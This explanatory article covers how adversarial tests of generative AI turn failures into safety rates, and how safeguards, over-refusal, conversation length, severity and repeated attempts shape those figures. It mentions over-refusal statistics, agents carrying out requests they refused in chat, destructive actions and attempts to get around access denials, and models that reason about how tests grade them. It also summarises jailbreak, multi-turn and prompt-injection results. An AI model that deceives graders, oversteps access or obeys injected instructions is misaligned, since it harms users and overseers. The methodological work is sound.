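# From adversarial test results to safety rates, safeguards and launch decisions

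## The adversarial test and what follows from it

In adversarial testing, testers give an AI model inputs that are likely to make it produce something harmful or forbidden, and they record how often it does so. The method applies mostly to generative models, which write text, draw images or carry out tasks on a computer in response to an instruction, called a prompt. The developer normally has a safety policy, a written statement of what the model must not produce or do. An adversarial prompt is one that a tester has written or chosen because it is likely to make the model break that policy. A response or action that the policy forbids is called a failure, or violation. Developers study the failures to repair the model and the software around it, and they use the number of failures as part of the evidence when deciding whether to release the model.

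Google's *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI*, a public guide for teams building products on generative models, covers the whole process in a few pages. Its definition of adversarial testing includes "malicious or inadvertently harmful" input, so a test has to cover users who mean no harm as well as people trying to attack the system.

### How it differs from an ordinary evaluation

An ordinary evaluation samples expected use. A team testing a contract summariser, for example, would collect contracts like those its customers will upload, in roughly the same proportions. The share of bad summaries in the test would then estimate the share customers will get. For an adversarial test, Google instead advises testers to select data that could bring out problematic output, including edge cases and examples unlike most of the data the model has been exposed to.

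Adversarial tests use hard prompts because serious failures are rare in ordinary use. If a model fails once in 100,000 everyday requests, an ordinary test of 1,000 requests has about a 1% chance of catching even one failure, while a product that handles millions of requests a day would produce dozens daily. Hard prompts expose such failures in a test of practical size, but the resulting failure rate no longer describes everyday use. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with OpenAI's flagship model, explains that OpenAI built its main safety test around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

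Google's guide is looser on this point. It suggests that adversarial testing can inform launch decisions by measuring, among other things, how likely a model is to output content that violates policy. The test directly measures that likelihood only on the prompts the testers chose. To estimate the likelihood in use, a developer also needs to know how often real users send similar prompts, which the test does not measure.

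Tests also have to get harder as models improve. Google's *Evaluate model and system for safety*, a page of its developer toolkit, warns that capable models have scored close to 99% on public benchmarks (standard test sets that anyone can run), which leaves little room to measure progress. OpenAI gives much the same reason for replacing its older tests with harder ones. A lower score on a new test may therefore mean only that the test is harder.

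### Explicit and implicit prompts

An explicitly adversarial prompt asks outright for something the policy forbids, or itself contains forbidden language. Under a policy against harassment, "Write a message making fun of my classmate's weight" is a mild example. An implicitly adversarial prompt looks harmless but may lead the model to give a harmful response. "Describe a typical nurse and a typical engineer" breaks no rule, but a model might answer it with stereotypes about women and men.

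Google defines implicit prompts differently on different pages. In the guide, it counts attempts to trick the model as explicit and reserves the implicit class for innocent-looking questions on sensitive subjects such as health, finance or religion. On the toolkit page, it also counts as implicit a request for plainly forbidden content that the writer has disguised, for instance with polite wording or a claimed professional reason. A person who disguises a request usually knows it is forbidden, while the nurse question may come from someone who means no harm. Two teams that report a failure rate for "implicit prompts" could therefore be measuring quite different things.

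Implicit prompts matter because automatic safeguards are worse at catching them. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), a study of text-to-image models, compared human safety ratings with those of automatic classifiers, which are programs trained to sort content into categories. It used five classifiers for the prompts and seven for the images, and took the highest probability of harm that any of them gave. Although a high score from one classifier was enough, the implicit prompts were still difficult for the text classifiers, and the resulting images for the image classifiers. The researchers suggest that the images may differ too much from the classifiers' training examples, or may be harmful in ways too subtle for the classifiers to detect. Classifiers have changed since 2024, but the difficulty remains. In 2026 OpenAI was testing conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's intent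 is typically clear only from the whole exchange.

### The workflow in Google's guide

Adversarial testing starts from the safety policy, because without one nobody can tell which responses are failures. The team lists the failure modes, which are the ways the product could break the policy, and then the product's common and uncommon uses. Google's examples of uses include summarising documents and making recommendations. The toolkit page says a test set must cover every policy for every use, so four policy areas and three uses make twelve combinations.

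Next the team needs test prompts. Google suggests running existing test sets first to establish a baseline, then testing more closely the areas where the product does poorly. Where existing sets fall short, people write a small "seed" set by hand, with dozens of prompts per category, and use software to generate variations. The prompts should vary in length, vocabulary and form of question, and cover a range of topics, identities and parts of the world. The set should not contain duplicates, because fifty rewordings of one question are counted as fifty prompts but the team learns little more from them than from the first. Google also asks teams to analyse the finished set for these properties.

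The guide says that seed prompts should resemble the inputs the system would receive in production as closely as possible, but also that testers should write them to cause a violation. Prompts can do both if the resemblance is in wording and subject, not frequency. Google also advises creative phrasing over highly toxic language, which existing safety features would probably detect. Testers therefore fit their prompts to the safeguards already in place, and how difficult they make the set directly affects the failure rate.

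Meier-Hellstern (2023), in *Responsible AI at Google Research*, describes how her teams at Google moved from writing prompts by hand to generating them at scale with language models, starting from a central store of prompts sorted by policy and use. Software then checks each set for similarity between prompts, cultural range, fit with Google's policies and the presence of both explicit and implicit prompts. The teams also work with outside communities to find what she calls "unknown unknowns". This seems necessary, because a model that expands a seed set is likely to stay close to the kinds of harm its writers had thought of. She reports no failure rates, so the article shows how Google organised the work but not how many failures it found.

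The team then runs the prompts, collects the responses and marks each one as acceptable or as a particular kind of failure. The person or program that marks the responses is called the judge. Google allows classifiers as judges but warns that they may be inaccurate for loosely defined categories such as hate speech, where people should check the uncertain cases. Meier-Hellstern says Google at first relied on human ratings alone and found them slow and inconsistent. It later wrote guidelines for the raters and had language models do most of the rating, with experts handling complex or ambiguous cases. Both human and automated judges make mistakes, which change the number of failures counted.

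The guide's last step, "Report and mitigate", is four sentences long. Google asks for a report with safety rates, visualisations and examples of problematic failures. Engineers should use these results to improve the model and set up safeguards such as filters and blocklists, and the report should also inform stakeholders and decision makers. Most of the difficulty in adversarial testing lies in this step, but Google gives no formula for a safety rate, no advice on which failures to show, and no threshold for launch.

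A team may go through the workflow several times before a launch. On the toolkit page, Google distinguishes development evaluations from assurance evaluations. The model's builders run development evaluations during training to see how far the model is from its launch criteria. A group outside the development team runs assurance evaluations at major milestones, and only high-level insights from these return to training. Google also describes red teaming, in which specialists attack the system without a fixed script, and external evaluations, in which independent experts design their own tests.

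### From failures to a rate

The first item in such a report might look like this invented example. A developer gives a model 1,000 adversarial prompts covering four policy areas and collects one response to each. A judge marks 80 of the responses as failures.

| Policy area | Prompts | Failures | Violation rate | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 200 | 6 | 3.0% | 97.0% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 300 | 12 | 4.0% | 96.0% |
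| Harassment and hate | 300 | 50 | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| Fraud | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 94.0% |
| All areas | 1,000 | 80 | 8.0% | 92.0% |

The violation rate is the number of failures divided by the number of units tested, here single responses. The safety rate is one minus the violation rate. Harassment and hate accounted for 30% of the prompts but 62.5% of the failures. An engineer would probably start there, although a manager might worry more about the six responses on self-harm. The developer in the example tested the model with no other safeguards switched on.

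### The layers of a deployed system

That last detail matters because users of a finished product seldom use the model on its own. Their requests pass through several safeguards, meaning any measures that prevent or limit failures.

Limits on accounts and access come first. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that only a small group of testers would at first get the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities, and that the model would refuse a broader range of requests from accounts the company rates as higher risk. The system may then check the text of a request against a blocklist and reject it if it matches a listed word, phrase or pattern. Next, an input filter, which is a classifier, scores the prompt and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. If the prompt gets through, the model answers it. The answer depends on the system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions from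 whoever built the product, and on the refusals the model learned in fine-tuning, the further training that changes its own behaviour. An output filter then scores the answer before the user receives it. The order can vary. Microsoft's *Content filtering in Azure AI Studio*, for example, says that customers can apply a blocklist to the input, the output or both. Many providers also monitor use for signs of abuse, partly after the fact.

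The provider and the customer's settings determine which of these layers are active. According to *Enhance Gemini model security with content filters and system instructions* (Ahmed and Iyer, 2025), Google Cloud's filters for child sexual abuse material and personal information are always on, while those for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit and dangerous content are off until the customer configures them. Microsoft's filters for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm are on by default, and customers can change them. If Microsoft's filtering system is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, with an error message that the customer's software has to look for, according to the company's *Content filtering overview*.

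Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 shows how much a single layer can change a result. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in seven languages in two configurations, once through its programming interface (API) with no system prompt, and once as on its consumer site, claude.ai, with a nearly final version of the site's system prompt. The share of harmless responses was 94.67% in the first configuration and 99.53% in the second, so the violation rate fell from 5.33% to 0.47%, a factor of about eleven. The ranking of models also changed. Fable 5.1 did worse than the earlier Claude Opus 5 without a system prompt (94.67% against 96.34%) but better in the claude.ai configuration (99.53% against 98.54%). Neither configuration included the real-time monitoring that Anthropic adds in production, so neither result describes the complete product.

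A safety rate therefore means little unless the tester states which layers of protection were on. Testing the model alone is reasonable because it shows what remains when a filter fails or a customer turns it off. OpenAI runs its main safety tests this way to check that the model's underlying behaviour is good enough, and notes that its tests of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's refusals) measure only one layer of protection. In the same document, its tests for users under 18 left the special protections for minors in place, so the two sets of scores describe different systems and aren't directly comparable.

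### Over-refusal

Safeguards also block some legitimate requests. The over-refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that a system refuses. An adversarial test made up only of harmful requests cannot detect over-refusal, because a system that refused everything would get a safety rate of 100%. Ahmed and Iyer therefore recommend two test sets, one of harmful requests and one of benign ones.

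Any layer can block legitimate requests. A blocklist containing the word "shoot" would turn away photographers. Google warns that classifiers can over-trigger on text that mentions identity groups that are often targets of abuse, as its Perspective API, a tool for scoring toxic comments, did when it first launched. Trained refusals can do the same. On cyber-related tests of its coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. OpenAI warned users that Astra's extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work that does not appear to be directly related to cybersecurity.

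In Anthropic's comparison, claude.ai had a higher harmless rate than the API, but its over-refusal rate was 0.34% rather than 0%. Because harmful requests are presumably a small part of real traffic, a small over-refusal rate can affect more people than a large fall in the violation rate. Suppose that one request in a thousand is harmful and that requests otherwise resemble those in the two test sets. Among a million requests, the claude.ai configuration would then prevent about 49 failures and refuse about 3,400 more legitimate requests than the API would. The refusal estimate is surely too high for real use, since Anthropic's benign set consists of sensitive subjects and most people ask about other things.

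Both rates can improve at once. OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and also refuses fewer harmless ones, though this is based on the company's own tests.

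## What counts as a failure and what the rate is a share of

To calculate a violation rate, the judge gives each unit in the test a mark y, which is 1 if the unit is a failure and 0 if it is not. With n units, the two rates are:

violation rate = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ) / n

safety rate = 1 − violation rate

In the invented example n is 1,000 and the marks add up to 80, so the violation rate is 8% and the safety rate is 92%. The two rates carry the same information but can leave different impressions. Indirect prompt injections, for example, are malicious instructions hidden in material a model reads, such as a web page. OpenAI reports that the share its model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra, which is less than four percentage points. The violation rate therefore fell by a factor of about eighteen, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

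The formulas do not settle what a unit is or which units deserve a 1. The testers have to decide both.

### One response or a whole conversation

Suppose testers hold 100 conversations with a model, which gives five responses in each, and ten of the 500 responses are failures. The violation rate per response is 2%. The share of conversations containing a failure is 10% if the ten failures fall in ten different conversations, but only 2% if they all fall in the same two.

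*CompanionSafe* (2026), a test of companion chatbots, uses the conversation as its unit. A language model plays the user and is instructed to put pressure on one safety rule. The chatbot sees only its character description, the dialogue so far and a fixed cue to respond. A judge gives the whole dialogue a single 0 or 1. The researchers generated 1,300 dialogues at each of four lengths, from one turn to seven, and calculated a separate rate for each length. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) instead measures the share of safe responses at each turn and continues after the first unsafe response. This shows whether a model recovers from a failure, which a single score per conversation cannot show.

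Whether success is counted per prompt or per conversation can change which model looks safest. Cisco tested 15 commercial models with about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 attacks across more than 1,400 conversations. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), attacks on Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 18% of the time with single prompts and 73% in conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts but had the lowest rate of all in conversations, about 8%. Cisco sells network and security products, so it has a commercial interest in alarming numbers, but it is hard to see how that would make the ranking differ between the two tests. Part of the gap between the single-prompt and conversation rates presumably comes from the extra effort an attacker can make in a conversation, not from the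 unit of counting.

### The names in use

Developers publish their results under several names, most of which are versions of the violation rate or the safety rate.

| Name | What it is the share of | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | Units that the judge marked as failures | Lower |
| Defect rate | The same, often with a minimum severity | Lower |
| Attack success rate | Harmful goals that the attacker achieved within the allowed attempts | Lower |
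| Refusal rate | Responses in which the model declined the request | Higher for harmful requests, lower for legitimate ones |
| "not_unsafe" (OpenAI's older system cards) | Responses that OpenAI's policy does not forbid | Higher |
| Safe completion rate (OpenAI) | Responses, including any actions, that OpenAI's policy does not forbid | Higher |
| Harmless response rate on violative requests (Anthropic) | Harmless responses to requests that break Anthropic's rules | Higher |

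OpenAI's two measures and Anthropic's are all safety rates, although each company applies its own policy. A refusal rate instead counts how often the model refuses. The same document can use both terms, so a reader needs to check how each is defined. In the Astra system card, OpenAI uses the safe completion rate for its main safety test but refers to refusal rates for its fixed set of jailbreak prompts. It defines the jailbreak figure as the share of attacks for which the model "successfully refused to provide unsafe assistance", which is closer to a safety rate than the name suggests.

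### Refusals and failures

The refusal rate would equal the safety rate if every refusal were safe and every other response were a failure. Neither is true.

A model can refuse and still do harm. It might begin with "I can't help with that" and then give the details anyway, and a program that searches for refusal phrases would mark the response as safe. Agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using other software, may also do harm through their actions rather than their text. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts to compare how models handled unsafe requests in chat and with tools. Models with tools often carried out requests they had refused in chat, in some cases as many as 66% of them. The paper concludes that a chat refusal rate overestimates the safety of agents. OpenAI's tests of agents therefore judge the actions a model takes as well as its final response. According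 to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company tests its newer GPT-6.2 models for failures that include destructive actions and attempts to get around an explicit denial of access.

The opposite case is a response that does not refuse but is useless. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) examined the common shortcut of counting any answer without a listed refusal expression as a successful attack. When the researchers put each request to a model 100 times, every request got at least one answer without such an expression, so the shortcut gave a success rate of 100%. Some of these answers were incoherent and did not address the request. An automated evaluation with a more specific definition of harm agreed much better with the researchers' own reading of the responses it had classed as successful.

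Labeling each property separately avoids this confusion. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) used a classifier that judged refusal and harm independently, and notes that a response without a refusal has not necessarily complied. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), which compared scientific agents with their underlying models, likewise warns that refusal rates do not show what the remaining responses contain.

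Whether to count a useless answer as a failure depends on the purpose of the test. A team that wants to estimate harm would mark it 0, because the answer doesn't help an attacker. A team that wants to know whether the model still refuses as it was trained to might mark it 1, because the model attempted an answer instead of refusing, and a more capable version might succeed. Both choices are defensible, but they produce different failure rates.

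Partial answers with warnings are harder to classify, because the effect of a warning depends on the subject. *Adversarial Robustness*, a public model ranking from Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations, allowed a model to describe a conspiracy theory and the evidence offered for it if the prompt or the response made clear that the theory was false. A disclaimer removes most of the harm in that case, but it would remove none from working instructions for a fraud, since a criminal can ignore it. A policy that requires only "appropriate warnings" would therefore leave the judge to guess when a warning is enough.

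Finally, a refusal may not be the safest response. Someone who mentions suicidal thoughts needs a sympathetic answer and directions to human help. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), which studied how eight language models respond to people who disclose such thoughts, acknowledges that detecting refusals cannot fully show whether a response was appropriate, particularly when the response combines refusal-like wording with real support. The research organisation Transluce instead scored 14 kinds of behaviour in more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants. It found that newer models had become much better at responding to obvious crises but still sometimes struggled with creative writing and role-play about suicide. A refusal rate would probably have hidden that difference, because it counts declining to write a story the same as declining to talk to a desperate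 person.

The rule for such cases can add more failures than were already counted. In the invented example, the judge found 6 failures among 200 responses on self-harm, or 3%. Suppose that 14 of the other 194 responses were bare refusals to people who seemed to be in distress. If the policy counts those as failures too, the rate in that area rises to 20 in 200, or 10%.

### Anthropic's recommendations of November 2026

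Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, a post published on 13 November 2026, addresses the problems with refusal rates and single-prompt tests. It offers recommendations based on the company's experience and does not report an experiment, although some press coverage called it a research paper. It defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. The evaluator should consider whether a response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe the harm would be. The definition covers people who ask for something harmful and people who mean no harm but could be harmed, such as someone asking about the right dose of a drug.

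Anthropic argues that a model could score well by refusing every question about suicide and still fail the people who asked. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company as writing that "when a user is in crisis, simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure." In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate questions while withholding operational details that would enable harm. It therefore recommends measuring unnecessary refusals as well as harmful compliance.

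Anthropic argues against single-prompt tests because people often get harmful information by escalating gradually. The Indian newspaper Business Standard describes one of the company's examples, in which a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question may look harmless, and only the whole conversation reveals the intention to target vulnerable people. Anthropic recommends having another AI model play the user and react to the answers, so that the conversation can develop differently each time. The model under test fails if any of its responses is inappropriate.

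That rule makes the conversation the unit and makes longer tests stricter, because every extra response is another chance to fail. Two developers could follow the recommendation and still get different rates from the same model if one used five turns and the other fifteen. Anthropic asks developers to document their test configuration so that others can reproduce the results, and the number of turns belongs in that record.

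### Severity

If each response is scored 0 or 1, an insulting joke and detailed help with a violent crime each count as one failure. A team can address this by counting only responses that meet a minimum severity, but the count then depends on the minimum it chooses.

Ten full-time testers wrote 1,000 prompts for Scale AI's ranking, which the company retired in January 2025. The company sorted the responses into "not harmful", "low harm" and "high harm". It always classed some types of content, including graphic violence and sexualised material, as low harm. High harm covered responses likely to count as harmful by any standard, such as hate speech, though mild cases of harm to children could still be classed as low. The ranking used only the number of high-harm responses, but Scale AI also displayed a "general harm" figure that combined high and low.

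Scale AI's stated reason for this arrangement is that companies disagree about low-harm content. For example, a companion app may allow sexual role-play that a general assistant should decline. A count of high-harm responses is therefore fairer to developers with different policies, but it does not cover the biased or sexualised responses that a particular customer, such as a school, might care about most.

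The cut-off for what counts as a failure can change which of two models has the lower violation rate. Suppose that 20 of the 80 failures in the invented example were severe, and that a second model had 60 failures on the same prompts, 30 of them severe. The second model has the lower rate if all failures count (6% against 8%), but the first does if only severe ones count (2% against 3%). Both comparisons are correct, so the choice between the models depends on how much worse a severe failure is than a milder one. A manager who sees only one comparison would miss this.

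### The rate as an estimate

A violation rate describes the responses that testers collected, but people normally use it to make broader claims, for instance that a model is safe enough or safer than the previous version. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading a safety evaluation the way scientists read a paper, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports.

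Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, turn those questions into a formal framework. They begin with an example of a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the old one. These percentages describe the people in the trial, but the claim that the new treatment is better concerns a wider population of patients. Statisticians call the observed percentage the estimate and the unknown quantity in the wider population the estimand. Comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other would not be a valid comparison, however many patients the trial enrolled, because it would be estimating two different quantities.

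In an adversarial test, according to Chouldechova and colleagues, three things define the quantity that the rate should estimate:

- The success criterion, s, states exactly which responses count as undesirable. Where the standard is a company policy, s is the verdict that an expert would give under that policy.
- The goal distribution, D, describes the harmful requests of interest and how common each kind is among them.
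- The conditions, C, cover everything else that governs the test, including the attacker's resources and information.

The estimand, α, is the probability that the system's response meets s when someone draws a request at random from D and submits it under C. The testers cannot observe α, so they estimate it by averaging a judge's marks over a finite set of prompts, using the judge in place of s and the prompts in place of D. When the attacker gets several tries at each goal, the testers must also decide how to combine the results.

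In the invented example, s is the developer's safety policy as an expert would apply it, and C is one response per prompt with no other safeguards. D is much less clear, because the developer chose 300 prompts on harassment and 200 on fraud, but we don't yet know what population of requests those numbers represent.

The researchers set two requirements for comparing rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two estimands (the quantities the rates are meant to estimate) must be worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate must be a sound estimate of its estimand. Precision alone satisfies neither requirement. For example, if undesirable behaviour were defined as any response that contains the word "hibiscus", a test could measure it perfectly and reveal nothing about safety. The researchers also note that most jailbreak studies equate safety with refusal,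 a criterion that others increasingly question.

Test conditions can matter as much as the choice of model. In Cisco's tests, switching on reasoning mode in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast roughly halved the attack success rate in conversations, a drop of more than 40 percentage points.

The framework does not apply to every adversarial test. The researchers accept that teams need no estimand if they only want examples of failures or want to discover problems they had not thought of. The framework also leaves the choice of D to the tester, which is probably unavoidable because a bank and a children's education company have good reasons to worry about different requests.

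### Prompts that break no rule

A success rate can be invalid because the prompts don't match their labels. Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a large comparison of jailbreak methods by Chu and colleagues, who had written 160 prompts, ten for each of 16 categories in major providers' usage policies. Even with no attack applied, the prompts succeeded 31% to 52% of the time, depending on the model, and 80% to 94% of the time in some categories. Either the models were very unsafe or many of the requests were acceptable.

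Many of the prompts appear to be acceptable. One in the adult content category asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and answering it would not violate the providers' policies under any reasonable reading. Chu and colleagues reported the highest attack success rate on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, over 80%, for prompts on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten prompts in that category and judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, that seven were borderline and that two were plainly not violations.

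A model that answers all ten prompts has a violation rate of 100% if the tester trusts the labels, 80% if the borderline prompts count as violations, and 10% if only the clear violation counts. The audit covers a single category and relies on the critics' own reading of the policy. Someone else might classify a few prompts differently, but it would take a very different reading to support the original figure. Including acceptable prompts also rewards over-refusal, because a model that refuses them gets a better safety rate.

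### The mix of prompts

Even if every prompt is sound, the overall rate depends on how many there are of each kind. It is an average of the rates in the separate policy areas, weighted by each area's share of the prompts:

overall violation rate = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ

Here v is the violation rate in an area, w is that area's share of the prompts, and k is the number of areas. The invented example gives 0.2 × 3% + 0.3 × 4% + 0.3 × 16.7% + 0.2 × 6%, which is 8%.

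Now suppose the developer doubles the harassment and hate prompts from 300 to 600 and the model fails at the same rate as before. That area then has 100 failures, and the whole set has 130 out of 1,300 prompts. The overall violation rate has risen from 8% to 10% with no change in the model. Without any harassment and hate prompts, the rate would have been 4.3% (30 out of 700).

A changed mix can also hide an improvement. If engineers reduced the harassment rate to 14% and then used the larger set, the model would fail 114 times in 1,300, an overall rate of 8.8%. The new version would look worse than the old one, even though it was better in one area and equal in the rest. The rates for each area avoid this problem if the prompts within the area stay the same. If a team wants one overall figure, it can fix each area's weight in advance and use the same weights for every version.

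Failure rates also depend on how testers select prompts. Scale AI's testers wrote 91.5% of their prompts without aiming at any specific model, to avoid favouring one design over another. OpenAI's fixed jailbreak set contains prompts from automated attackers instructed to break the company's past models, so OpenAI says it expects those models to score lower. Some of Astra's advantage over them on that set may therefore come from how the prompts were selected.

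### Why the rate is not the frequency of harm

OpenAI's main set of safety tests, Production Benchmarks, uses conversations that represent only the challenging cases in real use, and it tests the model without other safeguards. Both tend to make the violation rate higher than the rate in production, though the name could suggest that the tests measure the production rate.

To get from a test result to a frequency, a developer would need at least two more numbers:

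failures reaching users = requests × share resembling the test prompts × violation rate × share of failures that other safeguards miss

Suppose the invented model, with its violation rate of 8%, receives a million requests, and one in 10,000 resembles the test prompts. The model would fail on 8 of those 100 requests. If the other safeguards caught three quarters of the failures, two would reach users. If one request in 1,000 resembled the test prompts, 20 failures would reach users, although the test result would be the same. The calculation leaves out failures on ordinary requests, and it counts all failures equally, although a failure that reaches a user may do no harm or a great deal.

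OpenAI warns that scores in one system card should generally not be compared with those in earlier ones, because its policies, graders and test sets change. To allow a comparison, it prints results for older models beside those for the new one, though the older models' results may come from later versions than those it first launched.

A rate can help to rank models even when it misstates how often they fail. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI describes a study of models that often reason about how a test will grade them. These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases, so the test overestimated their misbehaviour. This surprised OpenAI, since a model might be expected to behave better when it knows it is being tested. Still, models with better test scores tended to behave better in production. The study concerned whether models heed warnings, and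 the same may not hold for harmful content.

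## How repeated attempts and attacker effort change the rate

In the invented example, the developer collected one response to each prompt. An attacker who gets a refusal can send the same prompt again and may get a different answer. Language models usually choose each word partly at random from the likely options, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, a model gives much the same answer every time, but at a higher temperature it may refuse a prompt nine times and answer it on the tenth.

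### From one try to many

Suppose that a prompt makes the model fail with probability p on each try, and that the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the next. The model resists a single try with probability 1 − p, and it resists k tries in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one failure is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try has an independent 8% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in ten tries is 1 − 0.92^10, or about 57%. In 50 tries it is about 98%.

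The overall violation rate can be used as p only if every prompt has the same chance of success. In that case, a rate of 8% means that ten tries would break 57% of the prompts in the test. But a model could also have a rate of 8% because it always fails on 8% of the prompts and never on the others, and more tries would then make no difference. The table compares these two extremes with a case in between, where one prompt in five fails 40% of the time and the rest never fail.

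| Tries per prompt | Every prompt fails 8% of the time | One prompt in five fails 40% of the time | 8% of prompts always fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 5 | 34% | 18% | 8% |
| 10 | 57% | 20% | 8% |
| 50 | 98% | 20% | 8% |

If prompts have different chances p₁, p₂ and so on of being broken on a single try, the expected share broken within k tries is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k over all the prompts. For a given average chance p, this share is highest when every prompt has the same chance, because further tries on a prompt that has already been broken add nothing. The share therefore lies between p and 1 − (1 − p)^k. For the invented model and ten tries, that range is 8% to 57%. No analysis of the existing 1,000 responses can narrow it, so the developer would have to run the same prompts again, several times each.

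The answer would also affect how engineers fix the failures. If the same 80 prompts fail every time, they can study what those prompts have in common. If every prompt fails now and then, chance determined which 80 failed in the report. A second run would produce a mostly different 80, so blocking the first 80 would achieve very little.

The formula assumes that the attacker only repeats the same prompt. An attacker who learns from each refusal should do better on later tries. But a provider that watches for abuse may close the account after a few attempts, which lowers the chance of success on later tries to zero.

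Published results suggest that failures are often unevenly spread. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security firm Gray Swan found that a single strong prompt injection succeeded 4.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If every attempt had had the same 4.7% chance, the rates would have been about 38% and 99%. More than a third of the targets withstood 100 attempts, so the model must have protected some of them much better than others.

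### Three attack success rates

Researchers have used the name "attack success rate" for several different calculations. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, distinguish three:

- The average over attempts is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts.
- The rate within N attempts is the share of goals for which at least one of N attempts succeeds.
- The rate across variants is the share of goals for which at least one of several versions of an attack succeeds, for instance several ways of disguising the same request.

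Suppose an attacker makes ten attempts at each of 100 goals, and 80 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The average success rate per attempt is 8%. If the 80 successes fall on 25 different goals, the attacker achieves 25% of the goals within ten attempts. Now suppose each of the ten attempts at a goal used a different disguise, and each disguise worked on eight goals. If they all worked on the same eight, the success rate across variants is 8%, and an attacker who knows one disguise gains nothing from the other nine. If no two disguises worked on the same goal, the rate is 80%.

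The most useful rate depends on the harm. An attacker may need only one set of working instructions for a weapon, so a developer worried about weapons should look at how often at least one of many attempts succeeds. With harassment, each abusive message does damage, so the average success rate over attempts gives a better idea of how much abuse the model would produce.

Luo and Han combine repeated attempts and variants in one measure with a fixed budget. An attack with more variants gets fewer repetitions of each one, so with a budget of 36, an attack with four variants would get nine tries per variant. This prevents an attack from looking stronger merely because its inventors tried it more often. As a baseline, the researchers also sent the models 100 harmful requests with no disguise at all, at a temperature of 1. These are the shares of requests that succeeded at least once in four of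 the six models:

| Model | 5 attempts | 15 attempts | 36 attempts | 80 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 58% | 83% | 94% | 98% |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 7% | 9% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 7% | 8% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% | 5% | 6% | 9% |

Vicuna, an early open model, eventually complied with nearly every request. Claude Sonnet 4 failed on 5% of the requests within five attempts. If every request had been equally likely to succeed, this would imply about a 1% chance per attempt, and 80 attempts would have succeeded on 56% of the requests, but they succeeded on only 9%. Repetition alone therefore achieved little against the newer model. Some of the increase from 5% to 9% could also come from the judge's occasional false alarms, which accumulate over many samples.

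A better attack made a much larger difference. With 36 attempts, the most effective way of disguising the request succeeded on 60% of the goals against Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 6% for plain requests. Against GPT-4o it succeeded on 98%, compared with 8%. But one kind of disguise, templates that told the model to play a fixed character, did worse than plain requests on both models, probably because, as Luo and Han suggest, developers have since trained their models to resist them. To judge an attacker's effort, a reader therefore needs to know the method as well as the number of attempts, since 36 attempts with a poor method may test a model less than one attempt with a good method.

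### Comparisons between unequal numbers of tries

Researchers have sometimes compared attacks that were given different numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues reanalysed two such comparisons involving models from 2023. Under their framework, rates can be compared only if the underlying quantities match.

Huang and colleagues introduced an attack that leaves the prompt unchanged and alters the settings the model uses to choose its words. They reported a success rate of 89% on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2, compared with 31% for a rival attack that adds an optimised string of characters to the prompt. But they collected 392 responses per prompt for their own attack, eight under each of 49 settings, and only one per prompt for the rival. A scoring program picked the most harmful-looking of the 392, and only that one went to the judge that decided whether the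 attack had succeeded. A prompt that succeeds just 1% of the time on single tries has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392.

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment to find out whether the settings mattered in themselves. They used the same 100 prompts on two sizes of Llama 2 and collected 49 responses to each prompt under every setting. The success rate of a single response stayed at about 0.2 under nearly all the settings and changed only at the highest temperatures, but the success rate within 49 tries rose steadily with temperature. At higher temperatures, many prompts became less likely to succeed on a given try, but more of them had at least a small chance, so more would eventually succeed. This is the same effect as in the first table above, measured in a real model. For single responses, the results mostly did not support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that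 some settings make a model more vulnerable.

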